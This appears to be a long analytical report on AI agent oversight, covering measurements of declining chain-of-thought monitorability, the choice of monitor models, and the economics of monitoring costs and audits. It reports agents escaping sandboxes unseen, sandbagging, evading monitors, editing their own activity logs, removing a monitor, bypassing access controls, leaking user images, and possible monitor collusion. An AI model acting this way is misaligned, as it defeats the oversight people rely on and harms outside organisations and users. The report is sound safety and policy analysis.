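Monitors rely heavily on an agent's chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers or acts. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, AISI and elsewhere called monitoring this text a useful but imperfect way to notice when a model intends to misbehave, and warned that the method might be fragile.

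AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. AISI's *Loss of Oversight* (May 2026) examines how monitorability could decline. It draws on 25 expert interviews and covers five sources of evidence: a model's behaviour, its chain of thought, its internal activity, the design of its memory, and training that makes it more honest. For each, it sets out what current methods depend on and how that could degrade.

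The May report mainly analysed what might happen. In December AISI published measurements from its tests of new models. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. The main figures appear in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news site 凤凰网科技.

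#### Reasoning without writing it down

AISI gave models mathematics problems and did not let them write out any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the best model AISI had tested before. A monitor that reads reasoning is most reliable when the model cannot do the task without writing down its steps, so models that can solve longer problems without written working have more room to plan without leaving evidence.

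*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, an independent study with a broader set of tasks, puts the figure at probably 15 to 40 minutes, and notes that a precise estimate is difficult because Astra solves nearly everything in the set. But the trend is clearly upward. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had predicted that models could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 by the end of the decade. It is less clear how far the result applies to misconduct, because a model that can do algebra without writing out its reasoning may still need to write down a long plan that involves unfamiliar systems.

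#### Control over what it writes

AISI also told models to leave certain things out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, though they still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often models do this in ordinary use, without explicit instructions.

In OpenAI's own tests, Astra followed instructions to alter its reasoning in 60.9 percent of cases, compared with 16.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 percent for GPT-5.5 Thinking, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*. These results are comparable and show a sharp rise within a few generations of models. In March, OpenAI had considered it good news that GPT-5.4 Thinking followed such instructions only 0.3 percent of the time, as The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reported. That result is not directly comparable with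 the others because the test used longer chains of thought, which are harder to control.

#### Escaping without an alert

In another test, AISI asked models to escape a simulated sandbox, a closed environment that limits what an agent can reach. The monitor could see the agent's actions but not its reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alert in 45 percent of the runs in which it tried. Earlier models did so in under 15 percent, and an unidentified newer model, code-named DERWENT, did so in 32 percent.

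AISI tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards turned off. The model refused the task in 64 percent of runs, so undetected escapes make up about 16 percent of all runs. The 45 percent figure is the share of attempts that ended in an undetected escape. It is not the monitor's miss rate, because the other attempts include some that failed to escape and some that the monitor caught. Part of the increase may come from models getting better at escaping rather than at hiding. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions, which suggests that it still works well when misconduct takes many conspicuous steps.

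#### Behaving differently under observation

Models also increasingly consider whether someone is watching. In one test before release, Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of runs whether it was being evaluated, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought. OpenAI found that agents write much less reasoning when they know a monitor is present. In some successful simulated attacks, Astra wrote no reasoning and only made tool calls.

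If a model behaves better whenever it suspects a test, its test results will make it look safer than it is in use. This also affects planted attacks, which are otherwise the best way to measure a monitor. A bank that plants them should make them hard to distinguish from ordinary work.

### What the decline means for monitoring

Other developers report similar findings. Google DeepMind acknowledges that Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than its predecessors. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* says that Astra can deliberately underperform in a test without being detected, and can sometimes evade the company's monitors when researchers ask it to carry out sabotage. OpenAI has found no sign that Astra hides coded reasoning in innocent-looking text.

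OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) suggests that the decline will continue. It found that better initial training and some changes to a model's design improve silent reasoning, and that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, can increase the model's control over what it writes. The study that OpenAI publicised in March found that one kind of reinforcement learning reduced this control by a factor of more than ten, so the effect may depend on how a developer does the training. OpenAI also cautions that silent reasoning and control are imperfect proxies for monitorability.

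Lower monitorability makes good results harder to interpret. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many serious flags as GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra may behave better, or the monitor may detect less of what it does, and we can't tell which from the number of flags. The invented bank would face the same doubt if it upgraded its model and its alerts fell by half. It would need to plant the same attacks before and after the upgrade to find out whether the monitor still caught them.

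AISI sees no sign that the trends will reverse by themselves, but it still considers monitors useful where misconduct is difficult to hide or requires long reasoning. Some practical evidence supports this view. OpenAI's agents have tried to alter records of their own activity and weaken monitoring, but their reasoning remained readable in those cases, and METR found no evidence that any had successfully tampered with it.

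### Should the strongest model be the monitor?

OpenAI chose one of its most capable models to monitor its coding agents. The argument for this is that a weak model may miss that a small change to a program disables a safeguard, and that a capable agent can produce changes that only an equally capable reader would question.

A monitor may share the faults of the agent it checks. If a model has learned that getting around restrictions is acceptable for finishing a task, a copy of it used as a monitor may approve when another agent does so. In the worst case, a model with hidden aims might recognise those aims in another copy and deliberately not report them. A smaller model might not help, since developers often train small models on the outputs of large ones, which could pass on the same faults.

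A researcher who works on OpenAI's monitor accepts that the company has to watch for collusion, but thinks the strongest models are currently the best monitors. Most of the misconduct OpenAI has seen comes from agents that are too focused on completing their task, or appearing to complete it. Such an agent has no obvious reason to protect another, and if its task is to find misconduct, the same focus could make it a better monitor. OpenAI also has several monitors, including older models, read each trace.

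The reply is reasonable about deliberate collusion but weaker about shared mistakes. In the second October case, an agent and its sub-agent both misread an ambiguous instruction as permission to remove a monitor, so they had no need to collude. Older models reduce this risk only if their errors differ from those of the newest model. Testing them all on the same planted attacks and comparing what each misses would show whether they do.

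*Monitoring Monitorability*, a study by OpenAI researchers, found that weaker monitors improve when they have more computing time and can read the agent's reasoning. Asking the agent follow-up questions and showing the monitor the agent's reasoning about them also helped. These gains depend on the reasoning being informative, so they may shrink as models learn to control their reasoning.

Monitors can instead use evidence that the agent does not write, such as the model's internal activity. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a critical essay, argues that OpenAI has no promising backup if chains of thought become unreadable, and that it was not using other methods that look inside the model. OpenAI has since partly addressed the second criticism. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, the system it described in October begins with activation probes, simple classifiers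 that look for suspicious patterns in a model's internal activity. To catch what the probes miss, a model also reviews a random 5 percent of the activity they don't flag. But training runs of the newest models and internal coding traffic are sensitive, so they skip the probes and go directly to a reviewer model that reads the agent's recent messages, reasoning and tool use.

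## What does monitoring cost, and which part of the cost is falling?

Running models is getting cheaper, but most of what the hypothetical bank spends on checking its agents' actions goes to the people who review flagged cases. Cheaper models therefore save the bank very little unless it uses them to reduce the number of cases people review. By contrast, models do nearly all the work of searching a huge archive of old records, so their price largely determines how much a company can search.

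### Four kinds of cost

The bank has to store traces, run the model checks, pay people to review cases, and build and maintain the system.

Storage costs the least. If each action adds 4 kilobytes of text to a trace, the fleet produces 2 gigabytes a day, or about 730 a year. At an assumed price of 2 cents per gigabyte a month, the bank could keep a full year of traces for about $15 a month. Scanned passports take more space, but the bank would probably keep those anyway. Storage matters more to a large developer. Lockwood, whose website collects technical details that AI companies have disclosed, notes that OpenAI processes more than 9 petabytes (9 million gigabytes) of logs a day. Keeping one day of those logs for a month would cost more than $180,000 at the same assumed price.

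Engineers write the rules, adapt them when the trace format changes, test the checks with planted attacks and fix what breaks. The cost of this work grows slowly with fleet size, because the same rule can check 1,000 agents or 10,000. Two engineers at an assumed $100 an hour would cost the bank $1,600 a day.

Fixes don't always last. During the incident that ended in the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI rebuilt an internal service that its agents had taken over, cancelled their credentials and tightened access. According to its timeline, the agents regained internet access through the same service that day. In October, METR and Redwood Research reported a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI said it had patched the flaws that affected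 its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this. Repairs can also interrupt a company's other work. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after an agent reached the internet in September, and resumed on 1 October.

### The bank's daily bill

The costs of model checks and human review depend on how many actions the agents take. Together they come to

daily cost = N(c₁ + p₁c₂ + p₂cₕ)

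where N is the number of actions, c₁ is the cost of the first check on one action, c₂ is the cost of the second check, and cₕ is the cost of one human review. The shares p₁ and p₂ are the fractions of all actions that reach the second check and a human reviewer.

At the error rates used earlier, about 5,000 of the bank's 500,000 daily actions reach the second check (p₁ = 1 percent) and 104 reach a person (p₂ ≈ 0.02 percent). The earlier calculation allowed ten minutes for each review, which may be too little. *50 петабайт улик* (Antipov, 2026) reports that OpenAI's staff take between 45 minutes and several days to examine one case in the company's own investigation. The calculation below uses 45 minutes per review.

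| Stage | Actions a day | Cost of each | Daily cost | Share of bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First check | 500,000 | $0.0002 | $100 | 2% |
| Second check | 5,000 | $0.02 | $100 | 2% |
| Human review | 104 | $45 | $4,680 | 96% |
| Total | | | $4,880 | 100% |

If model prices halved, the bank would save $100 a day, or about 2 percent of its bill. Even free models would save it only 4 percent. Making each review 10 percent shorter would save $468 a day, more than twice as much as free models would. The reviews take 78 hours a day, so the bank needs about ten full-time reviewers. About 92 percent of the bill pays for people to clear actions that were acceptable.

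The two checks still save the bank a lot of money. Running the second check on every action would cost $10,000 a day, and having people spend 30 seconds on every action would cost about $250,000. Models now do almost all the reading, but the small amount that people still do costs far more than the models' share.

All the prices in the table are assumptions, including the reviewer's wage of $60 an hour, though the model prices are at least plausible. Companies usually charge for models by the token, a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. ITPro's *OpenAI says some researchers are blowing through $7,000 in AI tokens* cites an index that put the price at 99 cents per million tokens on 5 September. At that price, $0.0002 pays for about 200 tokens, enough to read a short action without its history, and $0.02 pays for about 20,000, enough to read a good part of the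 trace. A first check using only fixed rules would cost almost nothing.

### Testing the assumptions

The 2 percent figure depends mainly on how many cases people review and how long each review takes. The table below changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Cases for people | Daily cost | Saving if model prices halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 104 | $4,880 | 2% |
| First check wrongly flags 0.1% of acceptable actions, not 1% | 14 | $740 | 7% |
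| No false alarms at all | 4 | $280 | 18% |
| A review takes 10 minutes, not 45 | 104 | $1,240 | 8% |
| A reviewer costs $150 an hour, not $60 | 104 | $11,900 | 0.8% |
| Second check passes on 20% of false alarms, not 2% | about 1,000 | about $45,000 | 0.2% |

METR assumed the $150 wage for skilled workers when it compared the costs of human and AI research, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. An investigator of unusual agent behaviour may earn closer to $150 than to the bank's $60.

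People account for most of the cost in every row, even the one without false alarms. Models would cost more than people only if several assumptions changed together. With no false alarms and ten-minute reviews, for example, the bank would spend $100 a day on models and $40 on people.

The table also shows that the bank gains much more from fewer false alarms than from cheaper models. Each false alarm a reviewer doesn't have to read saves $45, enough to pay for 2,250 runs of the second check. Suppose a better first check costs ten times as much per action but wrongly flags only 0.1 percent of acceptable actions. The bank would then pay $1,010 a day for models and $630 for people, which together are about a third of the original bill. Halving model prices would then save 31 percent of this smaller bill. The 2 percent figure applies to a bank that keeps its original checks, and a bank that moves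 more of the work to models would benefit more from later price cuts.

### What has happened to token prices

The index that ITPro cites was over $2 per million tokens in June 2026 and had fallen by about half by early September. If the bank's prices had followed the index, its model checks would have cost about $400 a day in June and $200 in September, and its total bill would have fallen by 4 percent.

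Two readings three months apart don't establish a long-term trend, and the fall may partly reverse an earlier rise. In late June, Accenture told staff to stop using AI for basic tasks because prices were rising quickly. An average price can also fall when buyers switch to cheaper models, even if no company lowers its prices.

Developers' own costs have fallen too. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI's research organization runs 3.1 agent-workdays of effort*, OpenAI says its GPT-5.6 Sol model helped improve the software that serves its products and reduced serving costs by 20 percent. Other software changes made token generation more than 15 percent more efficient. OpenAI has also designed a chip called Jalapeño, which it says produced 1.5 to 1.9 times as many tokens per watt at peak as the commercial systems it tested. The company planned to start using it by the end of the year. These are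 OpenAI's own measurements, and its customers benefit only if it passes the savings on.

### Is a finished task getting cheaper?

A lower price per token doesn't help much if a model needs more tokens to finish the same task. OpenAI argues that models are using fewer. According to its *The full stack behind abundant intelligence*, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved a record score on a set of coding tests while producing 54 percent fewer tokens than another leading model. OpenAI expects customers to pay less for successful work as models make fewer failed attempts. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 is cheaper to run than Claude Fable 5 and better at many tasks, according to *Opus Outshines Even Fable, Inside the Hugging Face Hack*. Opus 5 has five levels of reasoning, so the cost of a check also depends on the level the bank chooses.

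Many companies' bills have still gone up. ITPro reports that OpenAI's researchers each use about $600 of tokens a day, and some use more than $7,000. Uber, which had encouraged its staff to use as many tokens as possible, spent its entire annual AI budget in four months. The research firm Gartner projects that by 2028 a developer's tokens could cost more than the average developer's salary. These figures measure total spending, which also rises when people give models more work or harder work, so they are compatible with OpenAI's claim that each finished task costs less.

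METR has tested the cost of results more directly by measuring an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a person and an AI agent achieve the same improvement. The agent is cheaper than the person below that budget and more expensive above it. METR used a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. It estimated that people spend about 16 hours, or $2,500, on each 1 percent gain in speed in this contest. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run, and their horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. The Decoder reports that GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 achieved gains of about 1 and 1.5 percent.

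Cheaper tokens don't lower the cost of a task that a model cannot do. METR calls its estimate of human costs very uncertain, newer models may do better, and training a language model is very different from investigating an agent. Still, the result fits the bank's division of labour, in which models make many quick checks and people take the cases that need long investigation.

The closest thing to a finished task in monitoring is finding a harmful action. The bank finds about four a day, at about $1,200 each. Halving token prices would lower the cost of finding each one by only about $25.

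Cheaper tokens may also lead the bank to run more agents. If token prices halved and the fleet doubled, the model checks would still cost $200 a day, but people would have twice as many cases to review. Human review would cost $9,360 a day, and the total bill would nearly double.

### Savings from better design

Anthropic has reduced the computing needed for one kind of monitoring by far more than token prices have recently fallen. In 2025 it reported that its constitutional classifiers, models that screen conversations with its chatbot, added about 23 percent to the computing the chatbot needed. A later version adds about 1 percent. Much of the saving comes from monitoring in stages, starting with a probe of the chatbot's internal activity that takes very little computing.

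The bank could not count on the same 1 percent. Anthropic's classifiers screen for people misusing a chatbot, for example to get help making a weapon, and a single exchange often contains enough evidence of that. An agent's misconduct may be visible only in the history of its actions, so the second check has to process more.

Measuring monitoring as a percentage of computing costs also leaves out the cost of human reviewers. Suppose the bank's agents process 10,000 tokens for each action. At 99 cents per million tokens, the fleet costs about $5,000 a day to run. The two model checks add 4 percent to that cost, and the reviewers add another 94 percent.

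### OpenAI's search of 50 petabytes

In September 2026 OpenAI began searching its stored records for other cases in which its agents had done things they should not have done. The search covers about 50 petabytes and costs more than $500,000 a day (Kitson, 2026, *Investigation into AI hacks costs OpenAI over half a million dollars*). It is the largest retrospective review that any company has described publicly in this detail. OpenAI estimates that one person reading 240 words a minute without a break would need about 66 million years to read the same volume of ordinary English text.

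The search runs on about 7,000 of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 processors, and Antipov reports that OpenAI plans to add more. It works backwards through the records one month at a time. Models look for episodes in which agents changed a website, got around access controls, or used passwords and other sensitive data. Several rounds of AI checks narrow the results, and staff then examine every remaining case. Each case takes at least 45 minutes because they must compare the logs with what the model did and what access it had.

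The review has found incidents that were months old. On 18 June, an agent looking for medicine spending statistics bypassed access controls on the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and reached files that were not public. In the same month, agents obtained old non-public data about bushfires from a New South Wales government website. OpenAI did not disclose the bushfire case until October, which Kitson attributes to the amount of data the company had to examine. That disclosure brought the number of Australian government bodies OpenAI had alerted since September to six.

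OpenAI had warned more than 100 organisations by 26 September, though a warning does not mean that an agent broke in or took private data. "We err on the side of notification," the company wrote in a post, so that organisations can investigate possible weaknesses themselves (The News International, *OpenAI reveals new detail on Australia Medicare hack probe*). On 25 September, it also disclosed that its agents had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users. It would not say whether the images showed real people or when the agents had posted them (Seetharaman, Satter and Horwitz, 2026, *OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity*).

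By 5 October, about a month into the review, OpenAI had found nothing as serious as the attack on Hugging Face. It expected to find more cases and warn more organisations. On 24 October, The Straits Times reported that the review was still under way and put the number of organisations at more than 100.

#### Why its costs look so different from the bank's

If most of the $500,000 goes to processors, each one costs about $3 an hour. That is a plausible price for computing alone, so the figure may not include the staff who examine cases. At the bank's wage of $60 an hour, OpenAI would need more than 1,000 full-time reviewers to spend as much on people. Computing is therefore probably most of OpenAI's monitoring cost, and halving its price would cut the total by nearly half.

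Under the formula, the difference arises because OpenAI is searching an enormous number of old actions, and only a tiny share of them reach a person. The bank has far fewer actions, but its checks send 104 of them to reviewers every day. A few long investigations would not change this much for OpenAI, since a case taking three working days would cost $1,440 at the bank's wage, less than 0.3 percent of OpenAI's daily spending on the review.

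OpenAI's models almost certainly do not read the whole archive closely. English text takes up about four bytes per token, so 50 petabytes would be about 12.5 quadrillion tokens. At 99 cents per million tokens, reading them would cost about $12 billion, or 68 years of spending at $500,000 a day. OpenAI pays less than the market price to use its own models, but hardly so much less that it could read everything. Some of the archive may be images, duplicates or computer output that the search can skip, and simple filters probably discard much of the rest before a model sees it.

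The filters therefore limit what the review can find. An attack by hundreds of agents would leave so many records that the filters would probably flag some of them, so it's fairly reassuring that OpenAI has not found another one. The review gives less assurance about quieter misconduct, which might not match any of the filters.

### Speed as well as price

Outside investigators have to pay for models too. METR (2026) estimates that it used about $400,000 of computing on its investigation of the Hugging Face incident, which covered events between 26 June and 13 July. OpenAI provided this as free credits for its models. The sum is less than a day's spending on OpenAI's own review, but few outside organisations could easily afford it.

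Speed is a constraint as well as money, because companies that host models usually set a rate limit on how many tokens a customer can process each minute. Redwood Research says OpenAI gave the investigators more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and unusually high rate limits so that they could analyse the data quickly. In October 2026 METR asked for enough capacity to process about 400 million tokens a minute when searching a laboratory's transcripts. A full day at that speed would use 576 billion tokens, which would cost about $570,000 at 99 cents per million and over $1.1 million at June's price. The lower figure is slightly more than the $500,000 that OpenAI gives as the minimum for its own search. Using only the strongest models would probably cost more, since their prices tend to be above average.

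The invented bank would face the same constraint on a smaller scale. Suppose it discovers a new kind of attack and wants to search a year of traces, about 183 million actions, for earlier examples. Each action takes up about 1,000 tokens in the trace. Suppose also that the bank's host limits it to 2 million tokens a minute.

| Method | Cost | Time at 2 million tokens a minute | Time at 400 million tokens a minute |
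|---|---|---|---|
| First check on every action | $36,000 | 13 days | 1.5 hours |
| Every trace read once in full | $181,000 | 2 months | 8 hours |
| Second check on every action | $3.6 million | 3.5 years | 6 days |

The second check costs so much because it reads 20,000 tokens of history for every action, and most of that history is the same as for the previous action. Reading each trace once avoids the repetition, but it only works after the agent has acted. An agent's 500 daily actions come to about 500,000 tokens, which fits within the 1 million that Claude Opus 5 can take in at once.

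At the ordinary rate limit, the bank would need two months to read every trace once. If the attack were still succeeding, the bank would have good reason to start with the most recent traces, as OpenAI did, or to pay for a higher limit.

### Can models reduce the cost of human review?

OpenAI's newer monitoring system adds a step before a case reaches a person. According to BusinessToday, investigative agents can read a model's full transcript, work out how its actions fit together and decide whether a person needs to intervene. This step is the most direct way for cheaper models to reduce the largest part of the bank's bill.

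Suppose the bank spends $2 on an investigative agent for each of its 104 daily cases. At 99 cents per million tokens, that pays for about 2 million tokens per case, 100 times as many as the second check reads. If the agent correctly dismisses 75 of the 100 false alarms and passes on all four harmful actions, people review 29 cases, and the total bill falls from $4,880 to about $1,700 a day.

The saving would be smaller if the agent dismissed mainly the easy cases. If the remaining 29 took two hours each, the bill would be about $3,900, only 20 percent less than before. The agent might also dismiss harmful actions. If it dismissed one of the four that now reach the bank's reviewers each day, the reviewers would no longer see a quarter of them. To find out how often this happens, the bank would have to plant attacks among the cases and pay someone to check a sample of the dismissals. Checking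 ten dismissed cases a day, at 45 minutes each, would cost another $450.

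## How does cheaper monitoring change how closely agents are supervised?

When checks get cheaper, a company has reason to check more of what its agents do, and may end up spending more on checks in total. Much of the reasoning behind this predates AI agents and comes from the economics of crime and lending.

### Fines and selective audits

*Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1968) treats an offender as someone who weighs the gain from an offence against the expected penalty, which is the chance of detection multiplied by the size of the penalty. A fine of $200 with a 1 in 2 chance of detection has an expected cost of $100, and so does a fine of $10,000 with a 1 in 100 chance. Inspectors are expensive and fines cost the state very little, so the state can deter people more cheaply with few inspections and heavy fines, at least until the fine exceeds what an offender can pay.

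*Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) studies deals in which one party can see how a venture turned out and the other has to pay to find out. In the simplest case, the best contract looks like a loan with a fixed repayment, and the lender audits only borrowers who say they cannot pay. Borrowers who repay in full have nothing to gain from lying, so the lender doesn't need to audit them.

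Becker's trade-off mostly fails for agents, because nobody can fine one. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, argue that an agent has no interests of its own, so incentive pay does nothing. It can still depart from what its principal wants, because its instructions are incomplete or it relies on a document the principal never saw. That leaves monitoring and built-in limits on what the agent can do. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) instead models agents that respond to payments and to the chance of detection. It claims only that an agent with a lasting role and a memory behaves as if it cared about the future, which researchers could test. Even if that is true of ordinary tasks, a bank would be unwise to rely on it to protect passports.

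If penalties don't deter agents, the bank cannot make up for rare checks with harsh penalties. Checking an agent is useful mainly because someone can then stop the action, repair the damage or fix the agent. Checking 1 percent of actions does little about the other 99 percent, so cheap checks are more valuable for agents than for people.

Townsend's selective audits apply better to agents. When one of the invented bank's agents refers an application to a person, someone will look at it anyway, but an approval gets no further review, so it deserves an audit. However, Townsend's borrowers tell the truth because they expect an audit if they claim they can't pay, and the prospect of an audit won't correct an agent that misreads a passport by mistake. The bank also has to audit some rejections, which could be wrong or discriminatory even though the agent gains nothing from them.

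Fines can still influence the deployer. Darapaneni and colleagues model a company that can either comply with data-protection rules at a yearly cost k, or save the money and risk a fine F and a loss of reputation L. It complies if

k < ρ(F + L)

where ρ is the chance that a breach both occurs and leads to a sanction. In their Indian example, compliance costs 100 million rupees, the fine is 2.5 billion and the damage to reputation is 1 billion, so the company complies if ρ is above about 3 percent. They conclude that the regulator's ability to detect breaches matters more than the size of the fine. But the fine still matters. If ρ were 2 percent, the company would expect to lose 70 million rupees and would not comply, and doubling either the fine or ρ would change that.

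Cheaper monitoring can raise the chance of detecting a fault. In another example from Darapaneni and colleagues, an auditor inspects 8 of a company's 20 controls and notices a fault in an inspected control 80 percent of the time, so one audit has a 32 percent chance of finding a particular fault. Software that let the auditor inspect all 20 controls would raise that chance to 80 percent. Darapaneni and colleagues recommend more accurate or better-targeted inspections, but perfect accuracy on 8 randomly chosen controls would raise the chance only to 40 percent.

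### How many actions to review

Darapaneni and colleagues also offer a model of how much of an agent's work to review. The expected cost per action is

T(a) = c(1 − a) + ha(1 + βa)

where a is the share of actions that nobody reviews, c is the cost of reviewing one action, h is the expected harm from one unreviewed action, and β measures how far errors spread. The first term is spending on review. The second is harm, which grows faster than the number of unreviewed actions because one uncorrected error can cause others. If an agent records the wrong owner for a company, for example, every later check on that company starts from the wrong name.

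The cost is lowest where its slope, −c + h + 2βha, equals zero. This gives

a* = (c − h)/(2βh)

if the result lies between 0 and 1. If it is above 1, the company should review nothing, and if it is below 0, it should review everything. The table uses β = 1.5 and an expected harm of 30 cents per action.

| Cost of one review | Share reviewed | Review spending per 1,000 actions | Harm per 1,000 actions | Total |
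|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.20 | 0% | $0 | $750 | $750 |
| $1.00 | 22% | $222 | $506 | $728 |
| $0.60 | 67% | $400 | $150 | $550 |
| $0.50 | 78% | $389 | $89 | $478 |
| $0.30 | 100% | $300 | $0 | $300 |
| $0.10 | 100% | $100 | $0 | $100 |

Cheaper reviews can increase a company's monitoring budget. When the cost of a review falls from $1 to 50 cents, the company reviews 78 percent of actions instead of 22 percent. It spends about 75 percent more on review, and harm falls by more than four-fifths. Spending is highest when a review costs 60 cents. Once the cost falls to 30 cents, the same as the expected harm, the company reviews everything, and any further fall in price only reduces its spending.

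The model is conceptual, and its numbers are not based on estimates. Darapaneni and colleagues say that nobody has measured the harm per unreviewed action or the spread of errors in a real deployment. The results are also sensitive to small changes. In the text, the harm is a third of the review cost, but the paper's answer, that the company should leave 78 percent of actions unreviewed, requires a ratio of 0.3. With exactly a third, the answer would be 67 percent. The model also assumes that a review removes all the harm. Real checks miss some of it, so they have to be even cheaper before it makes sense to run them on every action.

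If errors did not spread at all, the company would switch from reviewing nothing to reviewing everything as soon as a review cost less than the expected harm. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) finds similar jumps in a model of a worker who decides whether to give a task to AI and how thoroughly to check the result. It argues that the jumps come from the cost of verification in general and do not depend on a particular formula. A company might therefore have no reason to change its supervision after several price cuts, and then good reason to change it completely after the next one.

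### Which checks the bank should run on everything

In the invented fleet, one action in 100,000 is harmful, so h is the average damage from a harmful action divided by 100,000. The bank should run a check on every action once h reaches the check's cost. The table covers each check on its own, on the assumption that it catches every harmful action.

| Check | Cost per action | Worth running on every action if a harmful one costs at least |
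|---|---|---|
| First check | $0.0002 | $20 |
| Second check | $0.02 | $2,000 |
| A person reading for 30 seconds | $0.50 | $50,000 |
| A full 45-minute review | $45 | $4.5 million |

Halving model prices would halve the first two thresholds and leave the other two unchanged. Cheaper models therefore justify more checking by machines but don't directly justify more checking by people.

Cheap checks can make expensive ones worthwhile by finding the cases most likely to be harmful. About 4 percent of the cases that reach the bank's reviewers are harmful, compared with 0.001 percent of all actions. At the 4 percent rate, a 45-minute review is worth its cost if a harmful action does at least about $1,150 of damage. If reviewers picked actions at random, that threshold would be $4.5 million.

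Darapaneni and colleagues suggest an overall limit on spending, based on Gordon and Loeb's 2002 result on information security. Under broad assumptions about how spending reduces the chance of a breach, a company should never spend more than about 37 percent of the loss it expects without protection. The bank's $4,880 a day would be within this limit if its agents would cause at least $13,300 of damage a day without monitoring, or about $2,650 per harmful action. But the limit conflicts with the review model in the same book. Under that model, a company paying 60 cents a review should spend $400 to prevent a loss of $750, which is 53 percent of the loss. The results differ because every additional review in the model costs the same and works perfectly, while Gordon and Loeb assume that the last risks are the most expensive to remove. Their assumption seems closer to what happened in the cases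 described earlier, but a company can't apply either result until it knows what its agents' mistakes cost.

### Expert reviewers may become scarcer

Cheaper models could make human review more expensive. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) argues that the cost of doing work with AI falls as computing power grows, while the cost of verifying it depends on human time and experience. The paper defines the cost of verifying a task as the expert's wage times the time it takes for the truth to emerge, divided by the expert's experience. An expert works faster than a novice, but the wage may rise faster than the speed. If doubling a reviewer's experience halves the time per case but multiplies the wage by 2.8, each case costs about 40 percent more.

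They expect the supply of experts to shrink for two reasons. First, people become good reviewers by doing routine work, which agents are taking over. The bank's best reviewers probably spent years checking documents by hand, which its new recruits may never do. Second, whenever experts correct a model, they create training data that helps automate their own jobs. As agents multiply, companies will have to ration expert review and rely more on samples and automated tests.

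Catalini and colleagues warn that when AI is used to verify AI, the proportion of work that appears verified can stay high while the proportion that is actually sound falls, because the systems share blind spots.

All of this is theory, and some of it follows directly from the model's assumptions. The model multiplies the expert's wage by the time until the truth emerges, so anything with slow feedback is expensive to verify by definition. The stated justification is that the expert remains responsible for the outcome the whole time. That may be true of an investor, but a bank reviewer who approves a client is paid for 45 minutes, even if the client turns out five years later to be a money launderer. Reviewing cases also builds experience, and the bank could train new staff on old cases whose outcomes it knows. Still, the bank should expect its reviewers to get harder cases as software clears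 the easy ones, and it needs a plan for where future reviewers will come from.

### Companies may buy too little monitoring, or too much

An externality is an effect on others that the decision-maker doesn't pay for. If an agent leaks a client's passport, the client bears much of the harm. Agents that OpenAI had failed to supervise likewise harmed Hugging Face.

In the review model, if a review costs 50 cents and the expected harm is 30 cents, the bank should review 78 percent of actions. If it bears only half the harm, it will review 22 percent, the same share as if it bore all the harm and reviews cost $1. If it bears a third, it will review nothing. The share reviewed depends only on the ratio of the harm the company bears to the cost of a review, so halving that cost won't increase reviews if the company also escapes half the harm.

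Catalini and colleagues add that verification produces tools, precedents and knowledge that help other companies. Each company pays the full cost of its verification but receives only part of the benefit, so in their model companies always verify too little.

*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) finds that owners of AI agents may also verify too much. In the model, agents divert some of their computing capacity from useful work to an unauthorised task, such as passing a test without solving the problem. Owners can pay for verification that makes this less rewarding. Each owner expects to hire more workers to match the extra useful output. But the number of workers is fixed, so when all owners verify more, they bid up wages and earn less than they expected. If this were the only effect, slightly less verification would make society better off.

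Diversion also raises the risk of a common loss, which destroys part of the whole economy's output. Owners ignore their own contribution to that risk, which leads them to verify too little. Either effect can be larger. Pinter's clearer result is that moving a little spending from AI capacity to verification raises welfare. Better control makes up for the smaller capacity, so useful output stays about the same while diversion and the risk of a common loss fall. In practice, a company would run a slightly smaller fleet and watch it more closely.

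Pinter works at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, but the paper gives the author's own views. Pinter got the paper's numbers, including a fairly low level of diversion, by asking AI models for plausible values, so they are weak evidence about real companies. The argument that companies verify too little seems stronger for agents with access to other people's data or systems, because the damage to outsiders is direct, while the effect on wages depends on nearly every firm changing its behaviour at once.

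### Larger fleets and wider permissions

Cheaper monitoring also makes more tasks worth delegating to agents. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) studies a principal who pays a fixed cost to check each round of delegated work. This cost does not change the best contract, but it can determine whether delegating is worthwhile.

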